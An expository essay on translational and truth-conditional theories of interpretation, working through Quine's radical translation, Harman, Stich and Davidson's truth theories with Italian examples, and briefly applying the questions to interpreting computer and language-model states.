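# Translational and truth-conditional accounts of interpreting minds and machines

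## What the two accounts disagree about

To interpret someone is to say what their words or thoughts mean. Philosophers of language have two accounts of what this involves. On the translational account, the interpreter pairs the words with words of another language. On the truth-conditional account, the interpreter states how the world must be for the words to be true. The dispute took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly over human languages, but it also applies to thoughts and the internal states of computers, since people interpret those too.

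Lepore, in *Conditions on Understanding Language*, has a character called Maria say "Sta nevicando" to a listener called Massimo, who understands Italian. Suppose a bystander wants to tell an English-speaking friend about Maria's sentence. She could offer a translation report:

- "Sta nevicando" in Italian translates "It is snowing" in English.

Or she could offer a truth report:

- "Sta nevicando" is true in Italian if and only if it is snowing.

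(Strictly, it has to be snowing where and when Maria speaks, and a fully developed theory adds such details.) Both reports are correct, and the same three English words appear near the end of each. In the translation report the words are in quotation marks, because the bystander is talking about the words themselves. She relates one string of words to another without saying anything about the weather. In the truth report she uses the words without quotation marks to talk about falling snow.

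### Mention and use

Philosophers describe this as the difference between mentioning an expression and using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates it with a man called Jim. Someone who says "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about the man, while someone who says "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name and says nothing about the man. Writers usually put a mentioned expression in quotation marks, but speakers mostly don't indicate them, so the difference is easy to miss in speech.

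One sign of a mention is that a synonym can't replace the mentioned word. "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but it becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor", although the two expressions mean the same thing. Theorists of quotation have not all agreed on a definition of use and mention, and some sentences both use and mention the same words. For example, a reporter who writes that Quine said quotation "has a certain anomalous feature" uses the quoted words to convey Quine's claim and also mentions them as the words he chose. The rough distinction is enough for Maria's case.

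Lepore's own contrast is between "translates" and "means that". He points out that the words "in English" fit at the end of the translation report but not at the end of "'Sta nevicando' means that it is snowing". The phrase needs a quoted sentence to attach to, and there is none after "means that". For the same reason, "in English" doesn't fit at the end of the truth report either.

The other test is to translate the whole report into a third language. Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, takes this test from the logician Alonzo Church and applies it to reports of speech. A French version of the bystander's translation report still contains the English sentence, because the report is about that sentence: *"Sta nevicando" se traduit en anglais par "It is snowing"*. A French version of her truth report contains no English: *"Sta nevicando" est vrai en italien si et seulement s'il neige*. Both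 versions keep "Sta nevicando", since both reports mention it.

### Languages, theories and contents

The object language is the language being interpreted, and the metalanguage is the language in which the interpreter states the interpretation. In the bystander's truth report, the object language is Italian and the metalanguage is English. One language can fill both roles, as in "'Snow is white' is true in English if and only if snow is white". A translation report can involve a third language. In the French version above, Italian is the object language and French is the metalanguage, while English is only the language of the sentence paired with Maria's.

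An interpreter needs more than a report on one sentence, because Italian has no longest sentence and its speakers regularly understand new ones. Each account therefore needs something finite that covers every sentence. For the translational account, this is a translation manual. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer, whom Lepore quotes, defines a manual as a finite theory that correlates the words and structures of one language with those of another, so that every sentence of the first is paired with a synonym in the second. He adds that a manual assigns no semantic values to the expressions of either language; it connects "neve" with the word "snow", not with snow itself. W. V. O. Quine made the manual famous by imagining a field linguist who compiles one for a wholly unknown language.

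The truth-conditional account calls for a finite theory about words that entails a truth condition for each sentence. A truth condition is how things must be for the sentence to be true. Donald Davidson built his philosophy of language on theories of this kind. Lepore and Ludwig write in *Davidson* that his interpreter wants to establish what expressions mean, whereas Quine's linguist wants to establish which expressions have the same meaning.

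The content of Maria's sentence is what she says with it, that it is snowing. Beliefs and wishes have contents too. Massimo can believe, hope or fear that it is snowing, and philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because they are attitudes toward something that can be true or false. Exact wording matters in reports of these attitudes in a way that it doesn't in most plain statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) has an example adapted from Quine, in which "cordates" are animals with hearts, "renates" are animals with kidneys, and the two are assumed to be the same animals. John may well believe that all cordates are cordates and have no opinion on whether all cordates are renates. So an interpreter who picks out the right animals can still misreport John's belief by using the wrong word for them.

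### Three questions

"Is interpretation translation?" sounds like one question, and people often argue as if it were. It covers at least three.

*What form should a theory of meaning take?* Ludwig (2017), in *Truth-theoretic Semantics and Its Limits*, distinguishes two senses of "theory of meaning." He reserves the phrase for a general account of what it is for words to mean anything, and he uses "meaning theory" for a finite theory of one particular language, such as Italian, that lets someone specify what each sentence means from its parts and how they combine. The question here is about meaning theories. A translationist holds that a meaning theory can give the meanings of Italian sentences by pairing them with sentences of another language, while a truth-conditionalist wants it to give the conditions in the world under which each sentence is true. One can take either side without any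 opinion about what goes on in an Italian speaker's head.

The two accounts disagree about what understanding a language consists in. When Maria says "Sta nevicando", Massimo immediately believes that she said it is snowing. A tourist standing next to him hears the same sounds but doesn't form that belief. On the translational account, the difference is that Massimo has a capacity that takes him from heard Italian to sentences of the language he thinks in, which may be an inner language called Mentalese. He may also have beliefs about what Italian words mean, but he doesn't use them to get from one to the other. Lepore holds instead that Massimo knows something about the meaning of "Sta nevicando", and that this knowledge is part of his reason for believing that Maria said it is snowing. Lepore leaves open whether the knowledge is conscious, tacit, or not quite knowledge at all.

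Ludwig connects these two questions by requiring that knowing what a meaning theory states be enough to understand any sentence of the language. This makes understanding a test of whether a theory has the right form. But even if knowing a certain theory would be enough to understand Italian, it does not follow that Italians understand each other by knowing it, since they might do so in another way. Lepore thinks that understanding does require knowledge of meaning, but grants that this step needs a separate argument.

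The two accounts disagree about what someone does when they attribute a belief or a saying to another person. Massimo goes home and tells an English flatmate, "Maria said that it was snowing." His report is true even though Maria used no English. Davidson's example is "Galileo said that the earth moves", which he analyses as two utterances. The reporter first says "Galileo said that", where "that" refers to the next utterance, and then says "The earth moves". The report is true if something Galileo uttered matches this second utterance in content, in which case Davidson calls Galileo and the reporter samesayers.

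Davidson calls finding one's own words for what another person said "a problem in translation", even when both people speak English. He imagines a man who says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then explains that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. After enough of this, it is no longer correct to report that he said there was a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, and "orange" would be a better word for what he meant.

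### Holding different answers at once

Nothing forces a philosopher to answer all three questions the same way, and the best-known figures in the debate do not.

Davidson is firmly truth-conditional about the form of a theory of meaning. In *On Saying That*, he requires such a theory to give an explicit account of the truth conditions of every sentence. Yet when he turns to attribution in the same paper, he has the reporter match one utterance with another, which is close to what a translator does. It is not quite the translational account, because the reporter has to use the sentence "The earth moves" and not just mention it. Davidson rejects an analysis on which the reporter puts the sentence in quotation marks, because a reporter who only mentions it has not said anything that could match what Galileo said. He also holds that the reporter's overall theory of what Galileo means by his words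 is indistinguishable from a truth theory for Galileo's language, with the reporter's language as metalanguage. Whether his account of attribution counts as translational depends on whether one looks at the matching of utterances or the use of the words.

As Lepore presents him, Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to defend the idea of Mentalese, is a translationist about understanding. On this view, a hearer understands English by translating its sentences into Mentalese, and the process could rely on the shapes of the symbols alone, provided that a good translation preserves meaning. But Fodor does not think that translation explains why a Mentalese symbol is about snow. He considers that a metaphysical question about the mind, and he finds truth-conditional theories of English as useless for answering it as translational ones.

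Fodor's further question belongs to metasemantics, the study of what makes an expression or a state have the content it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on theories of meaning compares it with the study of table manners. An anthropologist can describe which acts a community counts as rude at the table, and she can also ask what about the community makes it subject to these rules rather than others. The bystander's truth report is a description, and it leaves open why "Sta nevicando", a string of Italian sounds, has to do with snow. Schiffer answers that Italians use the sentence to communicate the thought that it is snowing, which raises the same question about why the thought has its content.

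The two accounts can also be combined in other ways. Schiffer holds that speakers need no internal semantic theory to use a language, even if the language has a semantics. Someone could accept this and still think that the right theory of Italian for a linguist to write down is a theory of truth conditions. That person would combine a truth-conditional account of the linguist's theory with a translational account of Massimo.

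### Why machines raise all three

People want to interpret the states of computers, but they can't tell what those states mean just by looking. Suppose a weather program stores the code 71 whenever its instruments register snow, and a language model reads "Sta nevicando" and computes an activation, the list of numbers that a neural network produces at one point of its processing. An engineer documenting either state must either pair it with the English word "snow" or say in what weather it would be correct. If the program prints "It is snowing" whenever someone types Maria's sentence, we can ask whether it understands Italian or only has a good lookup table. An engineer who says that the model believes it is snowing is attributing a propositional attitude, just as Massimo does when he says what Maria thinks. The metasemantic question also arises, but differently for the two machines. A programmer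 chose 71 to stand for snow, whereas the numbers in the activation come from training, so there is no one to ask what they were supposed to stand for.

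## Interpreting by translation into one's own language

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist who arrives, without a dictionary or interpreter, among people whose language has no known relatives. She has to produce a manual for translating their language into English, her home language. Quine calls this task radical translation.

Quine limits the translator's evidence to what an onlooker could record. In a passage that Dolan (1967) quotes, he identifies this evidence as the forces that reach the speakers' sense organs and the speakers' observable behaviour, including speech. This fits his general view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, that evidence has to come from things several observers can observe together.

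### From a rabbit to a manual

A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess, treating both as one-word sentences, like a shout of "Fire!" Waiting for people to use the sentence again would never show her when they would refuse to use it, so she asks "Gavagai?" herself, with and without rabbits around, and notes whether people assent or dissent. She doesn't yet know which response means yes, so Quine suggests that she guess and then check by repeating people's own remarks back to them, since people usually agree with what they have just said.

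The answers are evidence about what Quine calls the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" for a speaker. This is the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence, together with the set that would prompt dissent. A stimulation is a pattern of light, sound and so on at the sense organs, so a convincing toy rabbit can produce the same stimulation as a real one. "Rabbit" is a good translation of "Gavagai" if the stimulus meaning of "Rabbit" for the linguist is close to that of "Gavagai" for the speakers.

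The two rarely match exactly. Suppose a local fly lives only around rabbits. A speaker who sees the fly may assent to "Gavagai?" when no rabbit is in sight, and a linguist who has never heard of the fly won't know why. The speaker draws on knowledge about flies, but the stimulus meaning doesn't separate this knowledge from what the sentence means. Quine therefore relies most on observation sentences, on which all speakers give nearly the same verdict under the same stimulation, whatever else they know. "Rabbit" is close to an observation sentence. "Bachelor" isn't, since people who see a man's face will assent or dissent according to what they know about him. Still, any one English speaker assents to "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" on the same occasions. A linguist could discover a pair like this in the foreign language before she could translate either sentence.

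She can also identify some logical words by their effect on assent. If adding a word to a sentence reliably turns assent into dissent and vice versa, the word probably means "not". She can also list the sentences that people accept whatever the stimulation.

That gives her a phrasebook, but most of what people say isn't prompted by anything in view. So she divides the sentences she has heard into recurring parts and guesses which English words and constructions correspond to them. Quine calls these guesses analytical hypotheses. She revises them when they give bad results for sentences she has already matched. Once they cover the whole language, she has a translation manual. She can use it to translate even a remark such as "Pelicans are our half-brothers", which seeing a pelican would not have helped her translate.

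### Two manuals, no fact

A second linguist could do the same work and produce a different translation manual. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation is that both manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, under every possible stimulation, and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. More fieldwork wouldn't help decide between them, because both already fit all possible evidence. Quine concludes that there is no fact about which manual is right.

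*Epistemology Naturalized* (Quine 1969) gives one argument for this. A single sentence of a theory seldom has observable consequences by itself. When an experiment fails, the fault may lie with the hypothesis, the instruments, or some other assumption. Quine infers that the sentences of a theory have their meaning only together, so evidence can only support a translation of the theory as a whole. A linguist who translates one sentence strangely can then compensate by translating others strangely, as long as the whole keeps the same observable consequences.

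The compensation can extend across the whole language, so nobody has a realistic short example. The thesis remains controversial, and Dolan argues that it doesn't follow from Quine's analysis of radical translation. It depends heavily on whether Quine was right to limit the evidence to behaviour. If something else helps to fix what people mean, such as how their brains process a sentence, then two manuals could fit all the behaviour and one could still be wrong.

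### What the words refer to

Quine's other conclusion, the inscrutability of reference, is about words. Even if both linguists translate the one-word sentence "Gavagai" as "Rabbit", they can still disagree about whether the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to undetached rabbit parts. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

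The linguist could try to find out whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit parts by pointing at an ear and then at a foot and asking, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" But first she has to translate "is the same as". If she takes the foreign phrase to mean "is part of the same animal as", the speakers' answers fit rabbit parts just as well as rabbits.

Quine generalised this with what he called proxy functions, which assign to each object another object to stand in for it. For example, a tiny language might have three names and one predicate. "Pip" refers to a rabbit, "Dot" to a hen and "Sol" to a goat, and the predicate is "is white". The rabbit and the hen are white and the goat is brown. Under one proxy function, the rabbit's proxy is the hen, the hen's is the goat, and the goat's is the rabbit.

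We can reinterpret each name so that it refers to the proxy of the animal it used to refer to. "Pip" now refers to the hen, "Dot" to the goat and "Sol" to the rabbit. If we also reinterpret "is white" to mean "is the proxy of something white", it applies to the hen and the goat but not to the rabbit.

| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Proxy reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pip is white" | The rabbit is white | The hen is the proxy of something white | True |
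| "Dot is white" | The hen is white | The goat is the proxy of something white | True |
| "Sol is white" | The goat is white | The rabbit is the proxy of something white | False |

Sentences built from these with "not", "and" or "or" also keep their truth values, because the truth value of the whole depends only on those of its parts. "Exactly two things are white" keeps its truth value too, since no two animals share a proxy. The two readings also continue to agree when the facts change. If someone paints the goat white, "Sol is white" becomes true on both the ordinary reading and the proxy reading, because the rabbit is then the proxy of something white. A speaker who assents to the right sentences on one reading therefore also does so on the other.

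The rabbit's presence when someone named it "Pip" probably helps make the name refer to the rabbit, but causal links like this don't pick out a single object. In *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind*, Harman (1999) considers his own use of "Van" for a neighbour. It has causal links to the neighbour, but also to the neighbour's house and to Harman's wife, who passes on his messages. Harman thinks "Van" names the neighbour partly because of how he uses other words, such as "person". A defender of proxy functions would reply that we can reinterpret "person" too.

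The proxy example doesn't support the indeterminacy of sentence translation, because each sentence is true in the same circumstances on both readings. Quine considered his thesis about whole sentences stronger and more controversial than his thesis about reference.

### Harman on meaning at home and abroad

Quine's linguist ends up with pairs of sentences. Harman, in an essay first published in 1990, asks how such pairs could tell anyone what the foreign sentences mean. He borrows two terms from Quine. An immanent notion is one explained for a single language, like "*der* word", a term of German grammar for words that inflect like *der*, such as *dieser*. A transcendent notion, like "word", applies to any language. Harman then defines meaning in two steps:

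- For an expression E of one's own language, "E" means E. For example, "snow" means snow.
- An expression X of another language means E if and only if the translation of X into one's own language means E.

The Italian word "neve" translates into English as "snow", and "snow" means snow, so "neve" means snow. Giving a word's meaning by repeating the word, as in "'snow' means snow", is immanent because it works only for the home language. Translation extends this method to other languages. The conclusion adds something to a translation manual because it doesn't just mention the word "snow" but uses it to say what "neve" means.

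It isn't clear how much this adds, though. Harman asks whether the last word in "'rabbit' means rabbit" stands for an animal, a property or a concept. The simplest answer he considers is that it stands for the word "rabbit", so that "means" is short for "is synonymous with" plus a pair of quotation marks. On that answer, "'neve' means snow" is only a translation report that "neve" is synonymous with "snow", which someone could know without knowing what either word means.

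The approach also has trouble with expressions that the interpreter can't translate. If a foreign expression has meaning only when it translates into the interpreter's language, then that language can express everything that anyone can mean. Harman gives three reasons to doubt this. First, his English can't contain a translation of a richer language's truth predicate for all of his English sentences, because he could then form the sentence "This sentence is not true" and derive a contradiction. Second, he can't translate "quantum number", since he hasn't learned to use it as physicists do, and an explanation in words he already knows wouldn't give him that ability. Third, he cites a study of a five-year-old blind girl who used words like "red" and "green", and argues that no expression in her language can mean what a sighted person means by "red".

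He therefore weakens the approach so that an expression can have meaning if one could translate it into a language one can imagine coming to speak, for instance after studying physics. This seems right about physics, but it means having a translation into the interpreter's present language is no longer what makes an expression meaningful.

The alternative is to explain meaning the same way for every language, by describing how people use expressions. Harman tries this on a word N that turns a sentence A into a new sentence N(A). A and N(A) immediately exclude each other, and each follows immediately from anything that immediately excludes the other. Most readers will need a moment to see that N means "not", and some won't see it at all. A colleague pointed out that Harman's first attempt at the description fit the "not" of intuitionistic logic better than the ordinary "not". Harman concludes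 that a reader given a correct description of an expression's use doesn't understand the expression until she finds one of her own with the same use or learns to use the new one. He also thinks we need the description, because without it we couldn't say what makes a translation correct, so he combines the two approaches.

### Stich on belief reports

Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, applies a similar idea to explain how I can use a sentence of mine to report someone else's belief. He takes over Davidson's idea that "that" in such a report points to the words that come next, and treats saying those words as a small piece of acting. If I say "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury", I act out an assertion of "Lead floats on mercury" and say that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would have been the main cause of my assertion, had I made it sincerely in the usual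 way.

The claim has to be about what would have happened, because people can report beliefs that nobody has ever sincerely expressed, such as Stich's example that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles. Stich credits the general idea to Quine, who called quoting what others say an "essentially dramatic act" and extended this to reports of belief.

Stich first considered requiring Andrea's state to have the same content as mine, but settled on similar content because of cases like Mrs T's. He describes her in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, the preceding chapter of his book. His family employed her when he was a child. As a young woman she had been shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901, and in her sixties she still often talked about it. Then she began to lose her memory, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. A few weeks before her death,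 she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she herself had died.

Stich says that almost everyone he asked said she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. She had clearly believed it once, but there was no particular day on which she stopped. On his account, as she lost related beliefs, her state gradually became less similar to the state behind our own use of the sentence "McKinley was assassinated".

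Stich compares beliefs in three main respects: their causes and effects, the other beliefs surrounding them, and what the words that express them refer to. The context determines how much each matters. He imagines telling Mrs T that her husband is receiving electric shocks, and that to stop them she must press a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. She runs to the red button. Stich finds it almost irresistible to explain this by saying that she believes McKinley was assassinated. Her memory is no better than before, but now it matters what she infers from the sentence rather than how much else she knows.

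The same account implies that the truth of a report can depend on who makes it. Suppose another patient has lost the same memories as Mrs T and says, "Mrs T believes that McKinley was assassinated." He is comparing her state with the one behind his own use of the sentence, which is just as isolated, so his report is true. A historian who says the same thing is comparing her state with his own, and in most contexts his report is false.

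Stich's evidence is his own intuitions and those of people he asked, and he admits that such intuitions change with how one frames the question. He counts this in favour of his account, which predicts such changes. This is reasonable for the buttons, where we can see what changed. But if nobody says in advance which respects of similarity matter in a context, the account could explain almost any answer.

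Stich also answers the worry that similarity is too vague for exact reports. Context can make the standard of similarity strict, as it does in belief reports when exact words matter. A gallery visitor may call two portraits similar even if only one sitter has earrings. But a laboratory expert comparing a Rembrandt with a forgery would not say "They are very similar" if the forger had left out the earrings.

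### Doing without meanings

These accounts avoid treating meanings as objects. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas*, complained that such objects, whether ideas in the mind or abstract entities, are too elusive to support a useful science, and that it is unclear when we have one of them and when we have two. His linguist can write her whole manual without mentioning them. Stich likewise insists that beliefs don't need to have things called contents, and that ascribing content to a belief is just describing it in a certain way. But Davidson's truth theories don't need meanings as objects either, so this is no advantage over the truth-conditional account.

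A better reason to accept Stich's account is that it fits how people report beliefs. If a dog chases a squirrel down an alley and then barks at the foot of an oak, we say that he believes the squirrel is up the tree. We become less sure when someone asks whether the dog knows that squirrels are animals, or whether he could tell a squirrel from a machine that looked and smelled like one. A quiz show producer choosing questions may say that little Alice knows that E = mc², but nobody would say so if Alice had to use the equation to solve a problem. In both cases we become less willing to accept the report even though the dog and the child haven't changed.

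Sometimes no sentence in the interpreter's own language expresses what another person believes. Stich discusses an anthropologist's report that the Nuer, a people in East Africa, believe that a cucumber used in a ritual sacrifice is an ox. Quine advises suspecting the translation before attributing an absurd belief to anyone. If no better translation turns up, Stich suggests keeping the Nuer's own words and explaining how the belief connects with their other beliefs and with what they do. This may work very well, but it no longer translates the belief into the interpreter's language.

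### Is content relative to the interpreter?

If interpreting Maria's "Sta nevicando" means translating it into one's own language, then the result seems to depend on the interpreter. This is odd, because what Maria said, that it was snowing, doesn't depend on who was listening.

The dependence is harmless when interpreters differ only in language. The same temperature is 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and we have a rule for converting one number into the other. Similarly, an English and a French reporter use different sentences for Maria's remark, and we can use a translation manual to get from one to the other.

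Harman gives a related reply for cases where translation is indeterminate. "Gavagai" then means rabbit only relative to a choice of translation manual. Even "rabbit" means rabbit only relative to a manual if an English speaker treats English as one more language to translate. But the statement that "rabbit" means rabbit, in the immanent sense, doesn't require a choice of manual. This is how Harman understands Quine's remark that we end the regress by "acquiescing in our mother tongue and taking its words at face value".

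The reply helps less when interpreters have different beliefs. Quine's linguist follows a principle of charity, which means she counts the speakers as mostly right. In Harman's version of Quine's view, the correct translation is the one that makes the speakers agree with her as much as possible, within certain constraints. For Davidson, it is the one on which as many as possible of their statements and beliefs are true. She can't tell the two rules apart in practice, since she takes her own beliefs to be true. But if she wrongly believes that rabbits lay eggs, Quine's rule, unlike Davidson's, favours a translation on which the speakers believe it too.

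The historian and the other patient give different answers about Mrs T even though they both speak English, so there is nothing to convert. They aren't contradicting each other, because each is comparing her with himself, just as "She lives near me" can be true when one person says it and false when another does. This causes little trouble in ordinary conversation, where people share most of their beliefs. But a doctor who wants to know what is left of Mrs T's memory needs an answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. The doctor would do better to record which questions Mrs T can still answer and which button Mrs T presses.

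## Interpreting by a theory of truth conditions

Davidson modeled his theories of truth conditions on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. In the 1930s, Tarski had shown how to define truth for an entire language, starting from a short list of facts about its words.

### Tarski's requirement

Tarski defined truth for one language at a time. He needed a way to check that a proposed definition of "is true in L" applied to all the true sentences of the language L and to nothing else. His test, known as Convention T, is that the definition must entail a sentence of this form for every sentence of L:

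- s is true in L if and only if p.

Here a name of the sentence, usually the sentence in quotation marks, replaces "s", and a translation of the sentence into the metalanguage replaces "p". Philosophers call the results T-sentences. The bystander's truth report, "'Sta nevicando' is true in Italian if and only if it is snowing", is a T-sentence.

Segal's handbook chapter *Truth and Meaning* explains why a definition that passes the test must be right. A sentence and its translation are both true or both false. So if "Sta nevicando" is true, "It is snowing" is true too, and by the T-sentence the defined predicate applies to "Sta nevicando". If "Sta nevicando" is false, so is its translation, and the predicate doesn't apply. If the definition yields such a T-sentence for every sentence, the predicate applies to exactly the true ones.

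Tarski gave such a definition for an artificial language about classes. He doubted that anyone could do it for a language like Italian, which has no exactly specified grammar and contains its own word for "true". Its speakers can therefore say "This sentence is not true", and the T-sentence for that sentence is a contradiction. Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, had no serious answer to the paradox and proposed to work on the parts of language where it doesn't arise. He was more hopeful about grammar, because a theorist can begin with a well-understood fragment and extend it, for instance by adding a rule that turns active sentences into passive ones with the same truth conditions.

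### A truth theory for a little Italian

Consider a fragment of Italian with the names "Venezia" and "Firenze", the predicates "brucia" and "trema", and the words "non" and "e". A name followed by a predicate is a sentence. Speakers can put "non" in front of either predicate, and they can put "e" between two sentences to make a longer one. Seven axioms are enough for a truth theory:

1. "Venezia" refers to Venice.
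2. "Firenze" refers to Florence.
3. "Brucia" applies to a thing if and only if it is burning.
4. "Trema" applies to a thing if and only if it is shaking.
5. "Non" followed by a predicate applies to a thing if and only if the predicate alone does not apply to it.
6. A name followed by a predicate is true if and only if the predicate applies to what the name refers to.
7. A sentence followed by "e" and another sentence is true if and only if both sentences are true.

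(Tarski's own axioms use the converse of "applies to". He would say that a burning thing satisfies "brucia".)

The table derives the T-sentence for "Venezia brucia e Firenze non trema".

| Line | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Venezia brucia e Firenze non trema" is true if and only if "Venezia brucia" is true and "Firenze non trema" is true. | Axiom 7 |
| 2 | "Venezia brucia" is true if and only if "brucia" applies to what "Venezia" refers to. | Axiom 6 |
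| 3 | "Venezia brucia" is true if and only if "brucia" applies to Venice. | Line 2, axiom 1 |
| 4 | "Venezia brucia" is true if and only if Venice is burning. | Line 3, axiom 3 |
| 5 | "Firenze non trema" is true if and only if "non trema" applies to what "Firenze" refers to. | Axiom 6 |
| 6 | "Firenze non trema" is true if and only if "non trema" applies to Florence. | Line 5, axiom 2 |
| 7 | "Firenze non trema" is true if and only if "trema" does not apply to Florence. | Line 6, axiom 5 |
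| 8 | "Firenze non trema" is true if and only if Florence is not shaking. | Line 7, axiom 4 |
| 9 | "Venezia brucia e Firenze non trema" is true if and only if Venice is burning and Florence is not shaking. | Lines 1, 4 and 8 |

In line 1, the words after "if and only if" still mention Italian expressions. By line 9, those words are all English, used in the ordinary way, and they are about two cities.

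The fragment has eight sentences without the word "e", 64 with one "e" and 512 with two. There is no longest sentence, but the seven axioms cover them all. Someone who has learned the axioms can work out when "Firenze non brucia e Venezia trema" is true without having seen it before, because each word makes the same contribution wherever it occurs. Davidson thinks a theory of meaning should explain this ability.

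The axioms for "non" and "e" don't assign an object to either word. Davidson makes the same point with "the father of". When we put this phrase in front of a name, the result refers to the father of whoever the name refers to. That rule also covers "the father of the father of Annette" and every longer phrase of the kind, so we don't need to add that "the father of" stands for some entity. Treating the meanings of words as objects doesn't help either. If someone tells us that the meaning of "flies", applied to the meaning of "Theaetetus", yields the meaning of "Theaetetus flies", we still don't know what the sentence means.

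A truth theory does very little to explain individual words. Axiom 3 doesn't help someone who doesn't know what burning is. Davidson accepts this, and his example is "'Bardot is good' is true if and only if Bardot is good", which leaves anything puzzling about goodness unexplained. "Bardot is a good actress" is harder, because it doesn't mean that she is good and an actress. A theorist has to find an axiom for "good" that gives the right result for "good actress", "good mother" and all the other combinations, and Davidson didn't have one. He listed adverbs, belief sentences and questions among the other unsolved cases.

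### Davidson's reversal

To apply Convention T, Tarski has to know that the right side of each T-sentence translates the sentence on the left. He can take translation for granted because he is trying to define truth. Davidson wants to explain meaning, which translation preserves, so he can't make the same assumption. He instead assumes that we already understand "true" and uses it to explain meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson said that this difference from Tarski "only gradually dawned on me".

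In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson starts with theorems of the form "s means m", where "m" names a meaning, but gives them up because the named meanings contribute nothing to the theory. He then considers "s means that p". He expects the logic of "means that" to be as difficult as the problem he is trying to solve, so he replaces it with a new predicate and "if and only if", which gives theorems of the form "s is T if and only if p". If "p" is s itself or a translation of it, T applies to exactly the true sentences. Davidson presents this as a discovery, since he hadn't mentioned truth when he set out the problem.

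By 1973 Davidson had dropped translation from the requirement. His version of Convention T is much weaker and requires only that the sentence on the right be true if and only if the sentence on the left is. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" meets this requirement, because snow is white and grass is green, but it doesn't give the meaning of the German sentence. A T-sentence that does give the meaning is called an interpretive T-sentence.

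Davidson replies that a T-sentence has to follow from axioms about words that recur in other sentences. Suppose that today Venice isn't burning and Florence isn't shaking. Then the T-sentence '"Venezia brucia" is true if and only if Florence is shaking' is true. But to derive it in our fragment, a theorist would need axioms on which "Venezia" refers to Florence and "brucia" applies to things that are shaking. If Florence has an earthquake tomorrow while Venice is safe, "Venezia brucia" will be true according to these axioms, but no Italian will accept the sentence.

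The example depends on comparing different days, and Davidson builds times and speakers into the theory. "I am tired", spoken by a person at a time, is true if and only if that person is tired at that time. He also requires T-sentences to hold as laws, so that they cover circumstances that never occur. But he later conceded to the philosopher John Foster that an interpreter must also know that a theory of the right kind entails the T-sentences.

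### From sentences held true to a theory

Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* opens with a man called Kurt who says "Es regnet". Davidson asks what we could know that would enable us to say what Kurt's words meant (quoted in Khatchirian 2018, *Truth, Meaning, and Interpretation*). His second question, as Gross puts it in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, is what evidence could support this knowledge without already involving the idea of meaning. Davidson answers that we could know a truth theory for Kurt's language, and that the evidence for it could be the sentences Kurt holds true and the circumstances in which he holds them true.

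Suppose an interpreter who knows no Italian meets Maria. She can begin with observations such as this one:

- Maria holds "Sta nevicando" true at noon on Saturday, and it is snowing around her at noon on Saturday.

Holding a sentence true is already an attitude toward language, but an interpreter can recognise it before she knows what the sentence means, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. The interpreter can see that Maria takes "Sta nevicando" to be true without knowing what truth Maria takes it to express.

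Maria holds the sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes about the weather. The interpreter knows neither the meaning nor the belief, though knowing either would let her work out the other. Davidson therefore has her apply the principle of charity and assume that Maria is mostly consistent and mostly right about things in plain view. This holds belief fixed, so the interpreter can solve for meaning.

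The procedure then goes roughly as follows:

1. She looks for the logical structure of the language. If Italians hold a sentence with "e" in the middle true just when they hold both halves true, "e" probably means "and".
2. She turns to sentences that people accept at some times and not at others. After enough observations, she concludes that Italians hold "Sta nevicando" true when and only when it is snowing around them. Because she assumes that they are usually right about this, she takes it as evidence for the T-sentence that "Sta nevicando", spoken by someone at a time, is true if and only if it is snowing around that person at that time.
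3. She divides the sentences into words and writes axioms that entail the T-sentences she has evidence for. The axioms also entail T-sentences for remarks that have nothing to do with what is in view.
4. She compares the whole theory with everything that people hold true, and changes the axioms where another set would fit better. No theory will fit perfectly. She puts the remaining mismatches down to error, either theirs or her own.

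Suppose a film crew is blowing white foam over a street, and Maria walks round the corner and says "Sta nevicando". The interpreter could conclude that the sentence is true whenever white flakes are falling, or she could keep her T-sentence and conclude that Maria has made a mistake. If Maria sees the machine and takes back what she said, the second conclusion is better supported. Her first remark alone couldn't have settled this, because it fits both conclusions.

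Davidson thinks an interpreter has no alternative to charity. If she doesn't find enough agreement with a speaker, she has no reason to think she knows what the speaker is talking about. Suppose that, on her theory, Maria's word "neve" refers to snow, and Maria believes that snow is hot, grows on trees and makes good jam. It is much more likely that "neve" doesn't refer to snow, just as the man who said he squeezed two or three hippopotamuses for breakfast was talking about oranges. Davidson similarly claims that if someone's sentences showed no logical consistency at all, there would be nothing to interpret, so it would be wrong to call that person a very irrational speaker.

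The evidence may not be rich enough for radical interpretation. Ludwig argues in *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* that the data are too limited for the radical interpreter to achieve the goal Davidson sets. Davidson accepts that several theories will fit the evidence equally well. Some will assign different referents to the same words, as the two readings of "Pip is white" did.

### What this adds to a manual

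Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter do much of the same fieldwork, and both use charity. Davidson thinks his interpreter learns more because she uses sentences of her own language, while the linguist only mentions them. The bystander's two reports differ in the same way.

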